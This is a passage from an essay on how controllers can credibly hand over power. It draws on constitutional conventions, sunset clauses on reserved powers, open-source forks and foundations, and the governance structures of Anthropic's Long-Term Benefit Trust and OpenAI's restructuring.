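These cases are weaker evidence that guarantees persuade rulers to leave, since all 113 leaders left. In their book, Albertus and Menaldo find that dictatorships with an effective legislature moved to democracy under an inherited constitution at a rate 83% higher than those without one. This fits the idea that rulers leave more readily when they can shape what follows, but the evidence is indirect.

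### Philadelphia escapes its conveners

A controller can also shape a constitution by deciding who writes it. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes two kinds of outside pressure on a constitutional assembly. Those who call it and choose its members can restrict it from the start, and those who must ratify the result can restrict it by threatening to refuse. Both groups may have a stake in the outcome, and a parliament that writes a constitution tends to give parliaments a lot of power. Elster therefore recommends special assemblies that only write the constitution, and thinks ordinary legislatures should have no central role in ratification either. South Africa instead made its parliament the constitutional assembly, but the 34 principles and the court limited what parliament could do for itself.

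The Philadelphia convention of 1787 answered to both the Confederation Congress and the state legislatures. Congress called it for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that loosely joined the 13 states, and the legislatures chose the delegates. Any amendment to the Articles needed the approval of Congress and all 13 legislatures. Rhode Island, which benefited from the existing arrangement, did not send a delegation.

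The delegates met behind closed doors and wrote a new constitution that took power from both Congress and the state legislatures. They then changed the approval process so that specially elected state conventions would decide, and approval by nine would bring the constitution into force among the states that agreed. This removed Rhode Island's veto and prevented the legislatures from voting on their own loss of power.

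The delegates still needed some cooperation from the bodies they were replacing. Congress, which included several of the delegates, forwarded the text to the states without endorsing it, and the state legislatures called the ratifying conventions. Once nine states had ratified, in June 1788, the others had to join or be left out. Rhode Island ratified only in 1790, after the new Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

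The conveners kept some of their power. Each state had one vote in the convention, and the smaller states used theirs to secure equal representation in the Senate. The constitution still says that no state can lose its equal representation without its consent. State legislatures also chose the senators until 1913. The convention broke its instructions but left these reserved powers in place, because the people who sent the delegates were still strong enough to demand them.

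A controller who knows this history may hesitate to call an assembly. South Africa's negotiators found a better answer by letting the assembly write the constitution freely within limits that both sides had already accepted. Recipients should also settle who ratifies the assembly's decisions before it begins, because a founder's board with that power can demand changes until little is left.

### Paying a controller to leave

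More reserved powers make a controller more likely to hand over power, but they leave the recipients with less of it. Suppose a ruler values keeping power at 100, expects a penalty of 30 for refusing to leave, and thinks life after an unprotected handover would be worth only 20. Staying is then worth 70 to him, so he will leave only if guarantees raise the value of leaving to at least 70. A promise of personal safety and a secure income adds 35, which brings the value to only 55. A veto over constitutional amendments adds another 20 and brings it to 75, so he leaves, but the recipients can no longer change the constitution without his consent.

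The recipients could avoid this concession by raising the penalty. If the penalty for refusing to leave were 45, safety and income alone would be enough to persuade the ruler to go. The kind of guarantee also matters. An amnesty can be a serious injustice to victims, but it gives the ruler no power over later decisions. The recipients should prefer guarantees that protect him to ones that let him govern, and should be most reluctant to leave him the means of returning to power.

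A sunset clause on the veto can reduce what the recipients give up. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fourteen-year veto is worth about 77% as much to the ruler as a permanent one, or 15.4 instead of 20. His total is then 70.4, still just enough to make him leave, and the recipients get full control from the fifteenth year. A ten-year veto would be too short, because his total would be 68.

Reserved powers have ended in very different ways:

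| Reserved power | Built-in end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States: no federal ban on importing slaves | 1808 | Congress banned imports from the first permitted day |
| South Africa: cabinet posts for minority parties | 1999 | The National Party left in 1996 |
| Portugal: military council with the power to judge laws, 1976 | None, but no amendments for the first few years | Parliament abolished it in 1982 |
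| Chile: appointed senators | None | Reform abolished them in 2005 |
| Myanmar: a quarter of parliamentary seats for the army | None | The army seized full power in 2021 |

The American case shows how reliably an automatic end can work, but also the harm such a bargain can do, since it protected the monstrous slave trade for 20 years. Slaveholders accepted the date partly because slavery itself could continue and many expected to need to import fewer people by then. In South Africa too, the outgoing side needed less protection as time passed, because officials retired and white voters found that they could live with majority rule.

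Sunset clauses help most when the outgoing ruler's fears fade over time, the reserved power lapses automatically, and the ruler will by then be too weak to demand an extension. If the ruler is just as strong on the last day, the clause only postpones the commitment problem. An army does not grow old, because it replaces its generals, and this is one reason Myanmar's army refused even a gradual reduction of its reserved powers.

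The length of the clause would matter at least as much for an AI company. A founder might reasonably ask for protection from lawsuits, a secure income and a temporary veto over selling the company, and the recipients could grant all of these without much danger. Keeping a copy of the model weights, direct control of the data centres or the right to train the successor model would be more like keeping the army. Fourteen years would be far too long for powers like these, and even two might be too long. The block of votes Anthropic's founders hold is also a reserved power, and its effect depends on what else they control.

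An outside judge could help with such a handover, for instance if a new charter took effect only after the judge certified that it matched agreed principles. South Africa's court played this role between two sides that still needed each other. The ANC had the votes, while the old government's supporters held much of the army, the civil service and the economy, and neither side could have governed a peaceful country alone. But a founder who no longer needed the recipients might keep ruling without a certified charter, so the recipients would need the judge, the principles and an interim government of their own in place before the founder stopped needing them.

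## Open-source foundations and the freedom to copy and leave

Users of open-source software can copy a project and move to the copy, which citizens can't do with a country. The founder publishes the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. If the founder later breaks a promise to share control, other people can fork the project, which means developing an independent copy. They don't need a court or the founder's consent.

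A founder cannot easily take back the freedom to copy open-source code. Google released Istio, a tool that manages traffic between the parts of large online services, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants "irrevocable" permission to use the code. Suchter (2020), in *Open and neutral*, explains that people can copy, modify and sell the code, and are barred only from using Istio's name or logo in a way that would confuse consumers. A founder can put a stricter licence on later versions only if it has the necessary rights to all the code. No company could do this to the Linux operating system, because thousands of people own pieces of it.

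The right to fork limits how much a controller can gain by breaking its promise. Suppose a program is worth 100 a year to each user, no rival product exists, and moving to a fork would cost the user 20 a year in extra work. The controller can then charge up to 20 before users leave. Without the right to fork, it could charge nearly 100. In the earlier inequality, the right to fork reduces *K*, the value of keeping power, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the controller keep its promise. But if moving cost 60, the controller could charge three times as much, and it has many ways to raise that cost.

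### What a fork leaves behind

An open-source licence covers the code but not the project's name, which is usually a trademark, or the servers that test new versions and deliver them to users. The founder also keeps control of the accounts from which users' computers accept updates. The maintainers, who review and approve changes, may not want to work on the copy.

HashiCorp had published Terraform, a program for setting up servers and networks, as open source since 2014. On 10 August 2023 it announced that later versions would come under a licence that barred competitors from building rival products on them. It could do this because outside contributors had signed agreements that let it choose the licence. Companies that had built businesses around Terraform asked HashiCorp to reconsider, then forked the last open version and promised to pay engineers to maintain it. The Linux Foundation,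 a nonprofit that looks after many shared software projects, adopted the fork in September. The first stable release came out in January 2024 under the name OpenTofu.

Terraform users also download add-ons from a catalogue that HashiCorp runs. HashiCorp changed the terms so that people could use the catalogue only with Terraform, and OpenTofu had to build its own. The old licence still let people keep the code they already had. But the fork did not make HashiCorp change course, and in April 2024 IBM agreed to buy the company for $6.4 billion. The database company Redis partly backed down after dropping its open-source licence in March 2024. Some large users moved to a fork called Valkey, and in May 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again.

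Forking was much less useful in the dispute over WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of websites. Matt Mullenweg co-founded WordPress and runs the company Automattic. In 2010 Automattic gave the WordPress trademark to a nonprofit foundation, but the foundation licensed commercial use of the name back to Automattic and had Mullenweg on its small board. He also personally owned WordPress.org, the site that supplies updates and add-ons.

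In September 2024 Mullenweg accused WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites, of profiting from the WordPress name and giving little back. Automattic wanted 8% of WP Engine's revenue. When WP Engine refused, Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org, so its customers could no longer install updates and add-ons in the usual way. In October WordPress.org took over the page for one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons and replaced the add-on with its own version. WP Engine sued, and in December a federal judge in California ordered the defendants to restore WP Engine's access.

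WP Engine was free to fork WordPress at any point in the dispute. But its customers' sites would still have checked for updates on servers that Mullenweg owned, and a fork could not have brought over the thousands of developers who published their add-ons there. A court had to intervene because the licence did not cover what the two sides were fighting over. In June 2025 a group of WordPress developers, backed by the Linux Foundation, launched an independent system for distributing add-ons.

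### Founders who gave up the name

Python's founder could leave more cleanly because a nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation, had long owned the programming language's name. Guido van Rossum created Python and had the final say on changes, with the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". In July 2018, after a bitter argument over one small addition to the language, he gave up that role. He told the other developers "you all will be on your own", in a message that Coghlan (2018) quotes in a reply, *Transfer of power*. Edge (2018) reported in *Python post-Guido* that he named no successor and left the core developers, the people with the right to change Python's code, to decide how to govern it.

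The core developers first had to agree on how to hold a vote. Then they wrote seven competing governance plans, which ranged from a new single leader to a system with no central authority. In December, 62 of the 94 eligible developers ranked the plans, and the one that beat each of the others in a head-to-head comparison won. It created a steering council of five, which the core developers elect after each major release. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and a two-thirds vote can remove the council. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council and left after one term.

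Python's core developers agreed on a new way to govern the project in five months, while many countries fail to make a similar change in years. It helped that the project's leader was exhausted and wanted to step down, and that the voters were fewer than a hundred colleagues who mostly knew each other. Python's millions of users had no vote, but any of them could have taken a copy of the code and left.

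Google released Kubernetes, which runs software across large numbers of computers, in 2014. A year later, according to TechTarget's *IT pros hail Google's Istio service mesh donation to CNCF*, Google transferred the project and its trademark to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which the Linux Foundation had set up to govern the project. Google was slower to hand over the servers. In 2018 it gave the CNCF $9 million in credits so that the foundation could start running the project's testing and distribution itself.

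Google had also long promised to transfer Istio to the CNCF, but in 2020 it "suddenly reneged", as SiliconANGLE put it. Instead, it gave the trademark to the Open Usage Commons, an organisation it had just created. Google said this would let every company use the name on equal terms. According to Cloud Native Now's *Google Proposes Changes to Istio Steering Committee*, vendors that gave code to a consortium had until then always included the trademark, and IBM, another major contributor, was displeased.

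Nearly two years later Google changed its mind. The Istio project announced that the trademarks would move to the Linux Foundation but stay under the Open Usage Commons's guidelines. The CNCF would take over managing the build and test servers, and Google would keep sponsoring them.

Istio's code was open, so IBM could have forked it in 2020. IBM complained but stayed with the project, presumably because a copy under another name would have been worth much less. Google may have been more willing to give up control of Kubernetes because in 2015 it trailed Amazon in cloud computing and needed other companies to back its technology. Its promise about Istio had no deadline, and it could present a transfer to its own new organisation as keeping that promise.

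### Meta lets go of PyTorch

PyTorch is a set of tools for building and training neural networks, and most AI researchers who publish their code use it. Meta employees had written most of it. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) quotes developers who found its maintainers friendly, including one who would never have guessed that it came from Facebook. But the paper warns that control by one company creates an imbalance of power, with risks that include a licence change. Friendly maintainers don't remove these risks, because they can leave or get new instructions.

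In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's first board had representatives from Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022). It manages the project's website, code repository and social media accounts, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the founding charter, PyTorch Foundation (2022), the trademarks also go to the Linux Foundation.

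The charter reduces Meta's votes on fixed dates, so nobody has to certify that a condition has been met. If ten other representatives sat on the board with one vote each, the schedule would work like this:

| Period | Meta's votes | What Meta could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 12 of 22 | Pass ordinary decisions and block changes to the charter |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 8 of 18 | Block changes to the charter |
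| From September 2025 | 1 of 11 | Neither |

The charter has no rule for the year in between. Read literally, it would have cut Meta to a single vote in September 2023 and then given it back 44% of the votes a year later. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but the amended charter, PyTorch Foundation (2025), repeats it. Such a gap probably does no harm in a friendly consortium, but lawyers could argue about it for years if the controller came to regret the handover.

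The board's powers are also limited. The maintainers kept control of technical decisions, as PyTorch (2022) announced, and the board cannot change the licence or the rules for contributing code. It can remove the lead maintainer only with four-fifths approval. Meta also kept a good deal of power in practice. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that in July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes, because Meta ran its own products on an internal copy that the public version mirrored.

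Yue and Nagle studied how the handover affected people's willingness to work on PyTorch. The licence did not change, so any effect had to come from the change in who was in charge. They collected the code changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and worked out who employed them from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta was by then discussing the plan privately with a few companies. The averages in their regressions give the chance that a contributor was active in a given month:

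| Contributor's employer | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle put the increase in chip makers' activity at 47.1%, but by these averages it roughly doubled. They report a 25.7% rise for all outside companies together, though the part after the announcement was not statistically significant. Meta's activity fell back after a temporary rise, and a wave of its experienced contributors left the project just before the announcement. Since Meta employees had made more than 70% of all changes, the project as a whole gained very few active contributors. Yue and Nagle do not attribute Meta's decline to the handover, because Meta chose the timing. Meta also announced 11,000 redundancies that November.

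Their explanation for the chip makers is an economic problem called hold-up. A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make its chips work with PyTorch, and that code is useless for anything else. After the chip maker had written it, Meta could have dropped support for those chips. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because it depends on features that all users share. It could also move to a fork fairly easily, while a chip maker needs its chips to work with the version everybody else uses. So the handover seems to have reassured the companies least protected by the right to fork.

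ChatGPT came out soon after the handover and increased general interest in AI, so Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar project that Google still controlled. They found no comparable shift towards chip makers there. Seats on the first board did not explain the increase either, because it came mainly from chip makers without one. Nvidia, which had a seat and already had great influence over PyTorch, did not contribute more. The evidence still comes from a single project with no perfect comparison group, and Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no say over the analysis.

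The result gives a controller a reason to hand over power while it still needs other people's work. The chip makers were apparently satisfied with a change in formal control, even though Meta employees still approved every change to the code.

### Eight seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. A year later, it had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, and rival products such as ChatGPT and Gemini supported it.

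On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed a project each. The Linux Foundation (2025) named eight top-level "Platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP keeps its maintainers and technical independence.

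The right to vote depends mainly on money. The membership terms of the Agentic AI Foundation allot seats as follows:

| Level | Price for existing Linux Foundation members | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None listed |
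| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no votes |

By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members, and someone from Shopify represented the Gold members on the board. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, adds that the committee reviewing new projects had one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Anyone could watch the committee's meetings. Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon.

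The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can set the direction alone and that the foundation holds the trademarks. That is a real change from a standard that Anthropic owned, but Anthropic shared its control with a group of large companies, while the public can only observe. If each seat has one vote, any five of the eight founding companies can outvote everyone else. Developers who build on MCP have nothing like the ICANN community's power to dismiss directors. At the time of the transfer, MCP's two lead maintainers were the engineers who had created it at Anthropic, and the project's rules let them veto other maintainers' decisions.

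### Giving away a standard and giving away a model

A standard becomes more valuable to its creator when competitors adopt it. Claude can do more for Anthropic's customers if more tools work with MCP, but OpenAI would have been wary of relying on a standard that Anthropic could change at will. Nalley credits the neutral foundation with letting the two companies jointly develop an extension, which they launched in January 2026. So Anthropic probably gained by giving MCP away, and would have needed little outside pressure to do it. It kept its model weights, computing capacity, staff and the right to train the next model.

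Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. This is the closest thing in AI to a fork, and it offers some of the same protection. A company cannot raise the price of a copy on somebody else's computer or switch it off. The export controls that cut off every user of two Anthropic models in June 2026 could not have disabled downloaded copies. The licence may be more restrictive than an open-source one, though. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

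But people who download a model get only that model. Without the training data and methods, they can adjust it but would struggle to rebuild it, rather like users who have a program without its source code. Building a successor also takes enormous computing capacity. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A university with 100 of the same chips would need about 35 years to repeat the work, and the model would be obsolete by then. OpenTofu could keep up with Terraform because a few companies could afford the engineers. AI that writes good code makes a software fork even cheaper to maintain, but it lowers the price of a data centre much less.

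A developer can also stop releasing weights at any time. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that open-source AI was the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it approached superintelligence. People who had downloaded Meta's Llama models could keep their copies, but they had no claim on later models. If a controller's newest model were far more capable than any it had released, the old copies would do little to restrain the controller.

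A developer that released every model would still not share power equally, because a company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies as a group with 100. The recipients would also have no way to decide things together, since anyone with a copy could act and none of the others could overrule them.

An open-source promise is believable because the founder cannot withdraw the code, but this is dangerous with AI models because the developer cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. If a released model turned out to be able to help people make biological weapons, its developer could only warn everyone. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep their most capable models closed, but a developer who simply wanted to stay in control could give the same reason.

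Recipients might try to use the danger as leverage by keeping a copy of the weights and threatening to publish them if the controller reneged. The threat would be easy to believe if the model were harmless, but publication might not hurt the controller enough to deter it. Publishing a very dangerous model would also endanger the recipients, so the controller could reasonably bet that they would never do it.

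## Company shares and trusts that move control away from founders

A developer that keeps its best models closed can still hand over power by changing who controls the company. Anthropic has given a trust the right to elect most of its directors, and OpenAI lets a nonprofit foundation appoint all of its directors. Both arrangements rely on Delaware law, which governs most large American companies.

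In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who oversee the business for the shareholders' benefit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, states its public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

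This duty is a weak commitment because directors can choose almost any balance they can defend, and only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong. In a listed company, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. Many investors own that much, but they would seldom sue directors for giving too much weight to profit.

Share classes allow stronger commitments because they separate votes from money. A company can issue a single share that pays no dividends but elects most of the board. Founders usually use special shares to keep control after selling most of the company. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one share class (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Giving the special shares to somebody else instead takes control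 away from the founders.

A purpose trust is a convenient holder for such a share because it has no beneficiaries who might press the trustees to sell. But beneficiaries are normally the ones who sue careless trustees, so someone else needs the right to sue.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, this would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless of fundraising, so the founders could not delay the handover by raising money slowly.

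Anthropic kept to this schedule. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust had the right to elect four of them. But the trustees were slow to use this right. In April they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of their choices, Jay Kreps, resigned, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust therefore lacked a majority for at least four months, because it had elected only three of the six directors and shareholders had elected the other three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

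This had happened before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post, criticized the trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling an empty board seat. If the people given power leave their seats empty, a controller can keep that power without breaking the promise to hand it over.

Trustees choose their own colleagues and successors by majority vote. According to Zinner's summary, the final prospectus gives them one-year terms with no limit on renewal. When Anthropic filed it in November, four of the five positions were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) stresses that the trustees are independent of its management and investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic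 Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good body for overseeing a company but not for judging AI safety.

The trustees choose their own successors, which protects the trust from founders who might want to pack it with friends but also leaves the public with no way to replace a trustee who does the job badly.

### Undoing the trust

To allow for mistakes in the original design, Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would grow as the trust gained power, since the company would by then have more experience and more would be at stake. In principle this is a sensible way to entrench an untested institution, but it also means that the shareholders whom the trust restrains could abolish it if enough of them agreed.

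It is hard to tell how easily shareholders could override the trust now. The charter in force in early October let them convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, as loops points out. Any power to override the trust therefore had to be in the agreement that created the trust, which was not public at that point. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might oblige the trust to elect particular people. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that such an agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters did not intend this. A company that wants outsiders to believe in its commitment has good reason to publish the terms on which it could cancel that commitment.

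The right to enforce the trust is also narrow. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a statement that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The statement does not list customers, employees without large stakes or members of the public. If the trustees became too friendly with the managers, the people entitled to enforce the trust would mostly be those managers and investors who wanted higher profits.

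Defenders of the arrangement reply that the trustees' legal control could still matter a great deal in a serious disagreement. Anthropic's leaders may advise on appointments, and the trustees may often take the advice, but the leaders cannot appoint a majority of the board themselves.

### What the flotation changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under a new charter with five classes:

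| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
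| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class F was new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Before the IPO, holders of common shares elected two directors and holders of preferred shares elected a third, according to loops. The founders' company can now choose all three. Anthropic had spent three years moving board seats to the trust, but it has now also given its founders more votes, and investors lost the most influence as a result.

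The founders can keep these votes after giving away nearly all their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake, but the Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many ordinary shares they own or the company issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which add to their votes. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders would then decide the matter.

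Anthropic justifies Class F in its filing by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). This argument has some merit, because ordinary investors could otherwise have elected three directors and pushed for faster releases. Vonk notes in *Anthropic goes public* (2026) that the founders' letter keeps open the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Investors with a majority of votes could have made that hard.

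The founders and the trust can also block each other from changing the charter. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a change and the holders of a majority of votes to approve it. The trust elects most of the board and the founders have most of the votes, so neither should be able to rewrite the charter alone. Public shareholders cannot force a change on either.

Employees may be able to break this balance. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Zinner adds that, under the final prospectus, one of the trust's four directors needs an additional approval, which appears to come from the employees through their Class E shares. If they refused and the seat stayed empty, the trust would again have only three of six directors.

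Giving employees a say could protect the public if employees cared more about safety than the founders did. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board and threatened to quit. At Anthropic, a similar alliance might be able to win by voting instead. Managers also decide whom to hire and dismiss. If AI did most of the work, a few hundred carefully chosen employees might hold all the Class E votes, and the employee vote would then protect whoever ran the company.

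### When the founders' share ends

The founders' extra votes have no fixed end date. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the holding company for 90 days in a row, so at least five have to leave. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, the share would have about an even chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would have an even chance of lasting just under ten years.

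Those are long periods in AI, and the founders largely decide when control passes, because they can choose to stay. Meta's charter for PyTorch instead cut the company's votes on fixed dates, whether or not anyone at Meta was ready to give them up.

In their letter, the founders promise that their extra voting power will then pass to ordinary shareholders. But the new charter limits how those shareholders could use it. According to KSL, once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies used to adopt staggered terms to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer who won one election could replace only about a third of the board. Anthropic's shareholders would elect three directors at most, and might need three years to replace all three.

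The trust would keep its four board seats because Class T shares have no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The charter also provides for the end of Class T, or its transfer to someone who does not share the company's mission. In either case, directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, but that would leave only the weak duty to balance interests.

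It may also be too strong to say that the trustees "run" the company. The filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can give advice and replace directors, and according to loops, they receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. If the trust learned of such a release a week later, it could dismiss the people responsible but could not take the model back.

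Anthropic's managers have a chance to influence who becomes a trustee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independence. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee has no publicly disclosed veto, but the notice gives Amodei, who is also a founder, a chance to object in private.

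### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. OpenAI promised to cap investors' profits, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and to give anything above the caps to the nonprofit. It also reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern.

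Like a windfall clause, both promises were easy to make while enormous success looked unlikely. By 2025 it looked much more likely, and both disappeared. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, describes what replaced them. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It can now govern AGI only through its powers over directors and safety.

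OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, but an invented figure shows how the exchange works. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to $2 trillion in total, and that the nonprofit was otherwise entitled to about 2% of the profits:

| Total profits paid to owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share at 26%, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
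| $2.7 trillion | About $700 billion | About $700 billion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation does much better than before if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the case the caps were meant for. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also gives the Foundation, whose safety committee decides whether models are safe to release, a financial reason to favour speed.

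Investors could reasonably argue that few people would put hundreds of billions of dollars into a company that limited their returns, and that a nonprofit would have little influence over AGI if it could not afford to build it. Any controller that makes a generous promise early and needs more money later can make the same argument. If the recipients of that promise can refuse to let it be changed, they can at least bargain over what they get in return.

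### The attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a more drastic change, in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company and become a charity for causes such as health and education. Shareholders had little reason to object, but charities also answer to state governments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI, which is based there.

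The two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, without conceding that its critics were right about the law. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was complying with its legal obligations and that many of the arguments against it failed under a fair account of the facts. Jennings hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the revised plan, and in October both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

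OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out most of these conditions. The Foundation's Class N shares give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no such power. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

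The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and see the board's papers, but cannot be a member of the board. The Foundation can also demand staff, research and access to models from the company free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a useful protection because those who receive power often know too little to use their rights.

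The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a change. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

This gives OpenAI's promises an outside enforcer with lawyers and the power to subpoena and sue. Anthropic's trust seems to lack such an enforcer. Even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission, calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Stokel-Walker reports that Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, reached a similar judgement.

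But the agreement gives California only notice, not a veto, so an attorney general who disliked a change would have to persuade a court to stop it. A later attorney general could also agree to release OpenAI from the whole agreement. And the Foundation's board could choose to give up its Class N shares, which would end the rights attached to them.

The attorneys general also answer to their own voters. Delaware's attorney general represents humanity in this matter but is elected only by the voters of a state with about a million residents. California's agreement begins with OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state, and the agreement's preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. Keeping the company there helps California enforce the other conditions, but the wish to keep it could also make an attorney general reluctant to push so hard that the company looks for a way to leave.

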